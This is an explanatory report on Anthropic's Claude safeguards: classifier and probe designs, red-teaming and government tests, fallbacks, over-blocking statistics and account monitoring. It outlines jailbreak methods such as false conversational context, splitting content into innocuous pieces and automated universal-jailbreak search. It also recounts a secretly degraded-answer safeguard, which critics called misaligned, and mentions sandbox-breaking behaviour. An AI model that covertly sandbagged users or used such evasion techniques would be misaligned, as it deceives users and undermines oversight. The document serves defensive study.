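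In June 2026, as part of work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic proposed a finer scale that rates a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that works for only a few harmful tasks could still score highly on the other three.

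### What the US and UK government institutes tested

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also attacked the classifiers. They tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after deployment. The main account is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

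The testers had much better access than an ordinary attacker. Anthropic gave them prototypes, models with protections ranging from none to full, and documents that set out which requests the classifiers should block. They could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a small change to a prompt made detection more or less likely. An outside attacker learns only whether the system stopped an answer.

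Some of the testers' prompts misled the classifiers with false information about the conversation. Others disguised harmful content or broke it into pieces that looked harmless. The testers also built software that improved attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Anthropic patched the weakness to false information and improved the classifiers' ability to recognize disguised content. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured the system to deal with the whole class of similar attacks, not just that one. Anthropic doesn't spell out in its account what the restructuring involved, but the second generation's main design change fits the description.

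The institutes have confirmed the collaboration but published few details. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, and adds that the companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither gives a success rate or says how long an attack took. Outsiders therefore know that the testers broke early versions and that Anthropic responded, but not how much harder the classifiers then became to break.

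### Judging the request and answer together

The main weakness of the first generation of classifiers was that they checked the request and the answer separately, so an attacker could make each look harmless on its own. For example, "Heat it gently for twenty minutes" could come from a soup recipe or from instructions for making something dangerous, and only the rest of the conversation shows which.

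In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges Claude's answer together with the request that produced it. Like the old output classifier, it can stop an answer partway through. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often as with the original pair, but the new classifier needed 50% more compute.

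Attacks that hide content in this way also tend to make Claude less capable. Anthropic found that Claude's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74% to as low as 32% under some jailbreaks. This limits what an attacker gains, but the drop varied a lot between methods, so someone may well find a jailbreak that reduces Claude's capability less.

To reduce the compute needed, the researchers built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. A small one checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. But it must miss very few attacks, because the larger classifier doesn't check the exchanges it lets through. The researchers therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from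 their internal red-teaming.

The saving is easy to work out. Suppose that the small classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the larger one costs 3, which is roughly the ratio in the paper. If the small classifier passes on 10% of exchanges, the average cost is:

1 + (0.10 × 3) = 1.3 units

Running the larger classifier on everything would cost 3 units. The small classifier, which runs first, accounts for 1 of the 1.3 units, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Making the larger classifier cheaper would therefore save little, so the next step was to replace the small one with something that costs almost nothing.

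### How the probe works

As Claude processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, known as activations, at every layer of its network. It would normally use them once and discard them. A linear probe reuses them to estimate whether an exchange is harmful:

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is the position of a token in the exchange.
- ψₜ is the list of activations at that token, with the lists from all of Claude's layers joined together.
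- W is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns in training. W·ψₜ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
- b is a constant that the probe also learns.
- zₜ is the raw score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns the raw score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 3 becomes about 95%.
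- pₜ is the resulting probability that the exchange is harmful.

This is very little arithmetic for a language model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose sizes are public. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

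A probe that scores every token separately is jumpy, and one odd token could stop a harmless answer. The researchers dealt with this by averaging the raw scores over a sliding window of M tokens. They set M to 16, so the smoothed score aₜ is:

aₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A single spike now has little effect, while harmful content that continues for a sentence or two still raises the average. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In use, the system keeps a running average instead of a fixed window, because that requires storing only one number.

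The other problem is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, as in the first generation. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry question before one of them turns to weapons. The opening would then be labeled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other. An ordinary training method would push the probe toward giving the opening a 50% probability of being harmful, even though there is nothing wrong with it.

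The researchers' solution was to give some tokens more weight than others in the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(aₜ))

wₜ = exp(aₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(aₛ / τ)

The label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The weight wₜ is the share of the loss that comes from token t, and exp is the exponential function. The sum over s covers every position the probe scores, so the weights add up to 1. A low temperature τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores, and a very high one spreads it almost equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

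If an exchange had just two positions, with smoothed scores of −4 and 3, the first would get less than 0.1% of the weight and the second almost all of it. If the exchange is harmful, the probe therefore receives almost no penalty for giving the innocent opening a low score. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm and the penalty is large. This weighting suits a system in which one high score can end an answer.

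Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they hadn't used in training. When it used activations from every layer, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It beat the small classifier from the cascade and nearly matched the larger one, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made it worse, and removing both made it worse still.

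Google found something similar with its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe that passed 8% of cases to a language model made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. This suggests that the approach isn't specific to Claude.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

Anthropic's final system puts these parts together:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing its answer.
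2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two raw scores: final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.
4. If the final score is too high, the system blocks the answer.

So if the probe scores an exchange 2 and the classifier scores it −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. The classifier's negative score brings the result well below the probe's, but the probe's score still counts.

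The probe's score still counts after a more powerful classifier has checked the exchange, because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each can catch some attacks that the other misses. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the cascade's two classifiers, and it used less compute.

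The final system uses about 3.5% of the computing power of the original pair of classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The researchers ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real conversations without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of queries. That is 5,000 flags in ten million exchanges, compared with 38,000 at the 0.38% rate from early 2025.

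Anthropic's figure of an 87% drop probably overstates the progress, because the 0.38% came from a small sample and an older model. In the 2026 paper, the researchers' own version of the original pair refused 0.073% of production traffic, or 7,300 in ten million exchanges. The final system's rate is only about a third lower than that. It is also slightly higher than the rates for the exchange classifier alone (0.038%) and the cascade (0.036%), so the new system's clearest advantage is that it costs less to run.

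An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets flagged. Most people never ask Claude about pathogens or toxins, so the classifiers must disproportionately flag the biologists and chemists who do.

### Red-teaming the second generation

Anthropic tested the second generation much as it had the first, but with eight questions and a top payment of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

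| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (original pair = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Probe with classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

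These rates rest on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as weak as the original pair, we would expect to find between three and four in 198,000 queries, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. One more discovery would have doubled the final system's rate and put it above those of the exchange classifier and the cascade, so the ranking of the three newer systems is not very reliable. There is better evidence that judging the request and answer together helps, since the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries between them, less than half the original pair's rate.

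The tests also differed in more than their classifiers. The cascade protected Claude Opus 4 and the final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, so part of the difference in results could come from how readily each model refuses. For the cascade's test, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading guides, and changed the payments to reward universal jailbreaks more. Those changes should have made the later tests harder for a system to pass, which makes the newer systems' results somewhat more impressive.

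A bigger reason for caution is that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, which the program's participants had not. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, adding that it took substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no universal jailbreak for the final system. But because the participants missed the ones for the cascade, their failure to defeat its successor is weaker evidence than 1,736 hours might suggest.

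### Tests since January 2026

Other evidence suggests that skilled attackers with automated tools can break strong protections. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (December 2025) reported that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though the level of protection varied between companies. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against what it called "the best defended systems".

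Anthropic now uses classifiers against cyberattacks as well as weapons. Its public account of Fable 5's classifiers is much less technical than the January paper, so it is unclear how closely they follow that paper's design. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organizations and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected that someone eventually would, and suspected that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

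Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

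*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four companies' models, using software FAR.AI built to combine known jailbreak techniques. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, which is an easier standard to meet than Anthropic's requirement that it work on all eight questions. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested.

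FAR.AI tested each model's safeguards as a whole, so the result doesn't show how much of Fable 5's resistance comes from its classifiers. The estimates are also for a low-effort attacker who relies on the software. For some of the models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

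## What happens when a request is blocked

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. For example, someone who asks Fable how a particular toxin damages nerve cells might get the answer from Opus 5, with a notice that the model has changed. Opus 5 can answer most such questions well, but it would be less useful to someone trying to build a weapon.

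Anthropic launched Fable 5 with this arrangement in June 2026 and has changed the protections at least five times since.

### What the classifiers check

According to Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything Fable reads, not just the user's latest message. That includes files, web search results, Claude's memory, and content from connectors, which link Claude to other services. A request to summarize twenty documents can therefore trigger a fallback because of one the user hasn't opened.

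The classifiers cover four domains:

- Cybersecurity: building malware, attack tools and exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.
- Biology and chemistry: work that could serve medicine or weapons, such as virology, toxicology and drug design.
- Frontier model development: a narrow set of tasks involved in building the most advanced language models, such as designing chips for machine learning.
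- Distillation: attempts to extract Claude's abilities, including its summarized reasoning, to train another model. Anthropic worries that such a copy could have nearly the same abilities without the protections.

Less capable models have fewer of these restrictions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the rules for the two newest Opus models. The table shows what happens after a classifier flags a request.

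| Domain | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback, and narrower protections |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Distillation | An Opus model answers | Refusal | Refusal |

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, uses the same fallback models for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's because it is better at biology than Opus 5. Under the distillation rule, the Opus models refuse to repeat their reasoning word for word, but a user can still ask Claude to explain an answer or why it did something.

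### When the user gets no answer

In Anthropic's own apps, automatic switching is on by default. Claude reruns the flagged request on the weaker model and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. If the flagged text is still in the conversation, Fable may fall back again at the next message, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first.

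Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or send it to a weaker model. The weaker model has its own classifiers, so it may block the request too.

Developers who use Claude through the API, which connects it to their own software, have to set up fallbacks themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns a technically successful response with a code for why it stopped. A program that doesn't check this stop code might treat a block as an ordinary short answer.

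A refusal can also cost money. If a classifier blocks a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic charges for it in biology, distillation and frontier model development, but not in cybersecurity. Anthropic does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the classifiers, presumably because free refusals would let attackers probe them at no cost. It chose these three domains because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, which implies that false alarms are more common in cybersecurity. If the classifier stops an answer partway through, the user pays for the input and for whatever Claude had written. The user also pays for the fallback model's answer, at that model's price.

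### The safety margin

Fable's classifiers block some harmless requests by mistake, but Anthropic blocks others on purpose. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotaging a water system, help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic intends Fable's classifiers to block all of them.
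- High-risk dual uses include writing exploits and penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The classifiers can't verify that permission, so Anthropic means to block these too.
- Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction, and most of the safety margin lies here.
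- Benign uses include debugging, fixing known flaws and analyzing logs. Any block in this category is probably a false positive.

A classifier gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold widens the margin. The requests and scores below are invented to show the effect:

| Invented request | Harmful? | Score out of 100 | Threshold of 70 | Threshold of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
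| Explain how a password manager works | No | 5 | Allow | Allow |
| Fix a known bug in a login page | No | 20 | Allow | Allow |
| Find out why a server crashed last night | No | 30 | Allow | Allow |
| Check a shop's own website for weaknesses | No | 45 | Allow | Block |
| List a company's publicly visible servers | No | 55 | Allow | Block |
| Write part of an attack, with a false explanation | Yes | 60 | Allow | Block |
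| Write a lesson about a famous computer worm | No | 75 | Block | Block |
| Write a program that steals saved passwords | Yes | 85 | Block | Block |
| Write ransomware | Yes | 95 | Block | Block |

With a threshold of 70, the classifier catches two of the three harmful requests and blocks one harmless request. Lowering the threshold to 40 widens the margin, so the classifier catches all three harmful requests but also blocks three harmless ones.

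In practice, a wider margin would block many more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests are harmful. Raising the share of harmful requests caught from 90% to 99% would stop nine more of them. If the wider margin also blocked another 1% of harmless requests, that would be about 10,000 more, or roughly 1,100 for each additional harmful request stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm could be. It might be reasonable when the risk is a biological weapon, but it would make no sense for spam.

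The margin also limits what people gain from jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may only get answers to requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous ability, and from universal ones.

Anthropic can also reduce false positives without moving the threshold, by retraining a classifier to give the harmless requests in the table lower scores and the harmful ones higher scores. The classifier would then not have to miss more harmful requests. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of any improvement comes from a better classifier and how much from a narrower margin.

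### The launch and the hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. All three sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and users were to get a notice each time. The biology and chemistry classifier was broad enough to catch most requests on those subjects.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models of Fable's class had to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The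 same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity classifiers before the launch, but AISI had made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

Anthropic treated frontier model development differently. In Fable's system card, it disclosed that it had limited the model's effectiveness at tasks such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and that these limits "will not be visible to the user". Someone who asked for such help would get a worse answer without being told that the safeguard had been applied.

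Researchers objected almost at once. Understanding AI reports that some feared it would keep people from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Others thought a model that secretly gave worse answers would make all of Anthropic's releases harder to trust. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, called such a model "categorically misaligned". Another critic, quoted in Fortune (2026), argued that concentrating AI capabilities in this way slows scientific progress.

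Late on June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard at first. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic launch quickly with few false positives. The company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It also warned that the visible version would cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

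Anthropic later revised the system card to note that these safeguards no longer differed in kind from Fable's others. In a June 11 update on Interconnects, Lambert credited the company with a quick change but wrote that it didn't fully repair the broken trust. A hidden safeguard gives users a reason to suspect deliberate interference whenever Claude does badly, and a promise to stop doesn't entirely remove that reason.

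### The suspension in June and the new cyber classifier

On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of the Amazon researchers' report on getting past Fable 5's safeguards. In one case, the model had found a vulnerability and also written code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It therefore classed the finding as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin.

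Anthropic still worked with the government on a new classifier to block the technique. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. The only source for CAISI's favorable verdict on the old and new safeguards is Anthropic's summary, which includes no test results.

If Anthropic's assessment of the report was right, the new classifier's main effect was to block more harmless coding work in order to stop people from doing something they could already do with Haiku. The government may have been more concerned about what else the same technique might reveal than about these flaws, but Anthropic's account doesn't explain the government's reasoning.

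### The biology update in August

Anthropic turned on a new biology classifier in its own products on August 6 and announced it the next day. Cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock were to get it later. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

Fable could now answer most everyday questions about health and biology, such as what a lab result means, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier.

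Anthropic did not publish a matching figure for dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. It says only that it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. A reduction in fallbacks alone doesn't show that the classifier still catches dangerous requests, since turning it off would eliminate fallbacks too.

The update probably removed mostly false positives, because the original classifier blocked nearly everything in biology and most people who ask about biology aren't building weapons. But without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier is as good as the old one at catching the few who are.

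### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with the same biology protections as Fable 5 but revised cybersecurity ones. The revised protections allow people to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which developers write and edit, but still block them from doing so in compiled binaries, the form of a program that runs on a computer. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that the restriction also blocks some legitimate researchers who have only the binary.

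Anthropic reported 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. It also reported an 85% reduction in interventions on harmless medical and elementary biology questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents both figures as improvements in the new release. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* notes that the biology figure also applied to Fable 5, so it probably describes the August update again rather than a second cut of the same size.

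For cybersecurity, but not biology, Anthropic also published evidence about whether its classifiers miss harmful requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially every harmful example in Anthropic's own test set. In another test, an automated attacker had up to 400 attempts at each task and could go back and try a different approach after each block. Fable 5.1 was about as hard to beat as Fable 5 in that test. This suggests that Anthropic reduced false positives mainly by improving the classifiers, at least against attackers of this kind.

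Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that all 11 consisted of help its policy allows. That conclusion is a fair defense of the classifiers, but it also shows that a policy about individual requests can't rule out every harmful combination of requests.

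Fable 5.2 reduced blocks again, by about 55% compared with Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only two kinds, the figures imply that roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

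The 60% reductions in September and November can't be combined into an 84% reduction, because the first is in interventions per Claude Code session and the second is in blocks across three products. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

### How often requests trigger a classifier

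Anthropic has published two rates that seem to conflict. When it launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. In its January 2026 research on constitutional classifiers, it gave a rate of 0.05% of queries.

The first figure counts whole sessions. A session in which one request out of a hundred falls back counts the same as one in which they all do. The second counts individual queries. If each query had a 0.05% chance of triggering a classifier, independently of the others, the chance of at least one trigger in a session of 100 queries would be:

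1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 ≈ 4.9%

The two rates could therefore come from the same classifier if sessions were that long. The session length is hypothetical, and real flags probably cluster, because someone who asks one question about viruses is likely to ask another.

The two figures come from different systems. The 0.05% comes from the shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5, while Fable 5's rate comes from live use of a broader set of classifiers with a deliberately large safety margin. Fable 5's rate also predates Anthropic's later revisions and the change from a hidden safeguard to a visible fallback, so it is a poor guide to how often Fable 5.2 falls back today.

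### Complaints and Anthropic's replies

Blocks also affect some users much more than others, which an average rate doesn't show. The security company CovertSwarm wrote in *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post from the day after the launch, that an office worker would hardly notice the affected 5% of sessions, but for anyone doing security work, "that 5% is the job". Customers could also switch to other models. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

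Anthropic has never really disputed this complaint. It told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time. The later reductions are consistent with that, although the July classifier temporarily made matters worse for programmers.

Biologists have a stronger case, since even after the August update Anthropic advised against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. The company replies that useful and dangerous work can be almost identical. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A malicious researcher could describe a dangerous project in similar terms, and the classifier would have little basis for telling it from legitimate work.

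Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. This is a good argument for most users, but a weaker one for virologists, because Fable 5 passes much of their work to an older model.

Visible fallbacks solve the worst problem for independent evaluators, who can now see which model answered. But evaluators still can't use Fable to measure what the underlying model can do in a blocked domain. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is answering. Anthropic therefore ran its own cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. An outside evaluator needs special access to do the same.

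### Exemptions for vetted users

Anthropic mainly accommodates professionals by checking who they are and then relaxing the classifiers for them. This makes most sense for high-risk dual-use work such as penetration testing.

The exemptions apply to particular domains. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software, got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards when it launched in June. Anthropic planned a separate program that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones, since biologists have no obvious need for help with hacking.

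There are now two programs to which organizations can apply:

- The Cyber Verification Program is for security teams. It covers Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic intends to include future models. Opus 5.5 was not part of the program at first.
- The Life Sciences Verification Program gives organizations more permissive access to Claude for their own research and development.

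Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programs as recently expanded. An organization that gets Mythos instead of Fable gets a model that has different protections but is no more intelligent.

Companies can also use some of these abilities without verification. Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.2 to scan code for vulnerabilities and track whether anyone has fixed them. Customers get help with this defensive work without direct access to a model that would also write exploits.

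Verification can lift some restrictions and leave others in place. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers block prohibited uses and, "at general access", high-risk dual uses. This wording suggests that a verified penetration tester can get help with an exploit but would still have no approved way to get help with ransomware. The arrangement has risks, since someone could steal a verified account or misuse one from inside a trusted organization.

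### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic has turned its June proposal for rating jailbreaks into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on each of the four criteria in the proposal:

- Capability gain over existing tools: the top score of 4 is for help that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work and could have severe consequences.
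- Breadth: a jailbreak that works for only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization: the score is higher the less effort and skill an attacker needs after learning the technique.
- Discoverability: a public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work to find can score 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessment ends there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level. They can't lower that level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

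Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could. The same result today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if the model doesn't change.

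The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds to the danger. If several companies release models that can help with the same attack, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little and gets a low score, even though the attack has become easier for everyone. Governments may care more about the total danger.

The scale also supports Anthropic's position in the June dispute. Anthropic says much weaker models could find everything in Amazon's report, so the finding would probably rate CJS-0. That rating may well be right, but Anthropic made the jailbroken model and helped write the scale. The scale would be more convincing if independent assessors did the scoring and the government agreed in advance which levels justify action.

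Anthropic has released the framework as an early draft and asked for criticism. It also opened a program on HackerOne for researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

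## Monitoring of use, account bans and appeals

The classifiers that block dangerous requests evaluate one exchange at a time, so they can miss abuse made up of many harmless-looking requests. For example, someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing their own site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their ads. Safeguards therefore also looks for patterns across all of an account's conversations and across many accounts.

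### Summarizing an account's activity

To find misuse within one account, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, which it developed around the launch of computer use in October 2024. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how it works:

1. A Claude model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world results, and details such as the language.
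2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the account. The report breaks down the types of use, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model also rates how harmful the activity looks, using definitions and examples from Anthropic. Its instructions are to flag obviously harmful use even if no definition covers it.
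4. A member of Safeguards reads the reports that look worrying. If they agree that there may be a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Suppose that an invented account has 300 conversations in two weeks, averaging 20,000 tokens each. That is 6 million tokens, far too much for the models of the time to read at once. At 300 tokens each, the summaries come to only 90,000 tokens. Four of them might look like this:

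| Conversation | Summary |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | The user wants a friendly café review that mentions the scones. Claude writes it. |
| 87 | The user wants a café review in the voice of a retired teacher. Claude writes it. |
| 140 | The user wants Claude to fill in a sign-up form on a review site. Claude does so. |
| 203 | The user wants 40 realistic names for reviewers. Claude lists them. |

Although none of these requests is suspicious by itself, together they suggest that the user is posting fake reviews, which the Usage Policy prohibits, so the model flags the account. The reviewer opens the cited conversations and a few others, finds that the user is a programmer filling a website with dummy text before its launch, and closes the case.

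Safeguards staff checked the first step by comparing summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues also found the account reports highly reliable, but they give no figure for this or for how many abusive accounts the method misses. To estimate the misses, people would have to read unflagged conversations, and avoiding that was one reason for developing the method.

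The system flagged some attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the definitions hadn't mentioned. Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the worst abuse of computer use Anthropic had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Claude could do much less on a computer then, so this is weak evidence about how people misuse it now. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using the method to monitor for cyberattacks.

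### Finding patterns across accounts with Clio

A spammer can spread spam across a hundred accounts so that each looks normal. To find such patterns, Anthropic uses Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), which groups conversations from many users by topic (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model describes each conversation in a sentence or so, and the software converts the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm then groups conversations with similar numbers, and another model writes a title and short summary for each group. Analysts can browse from broad topics to narrow ones.

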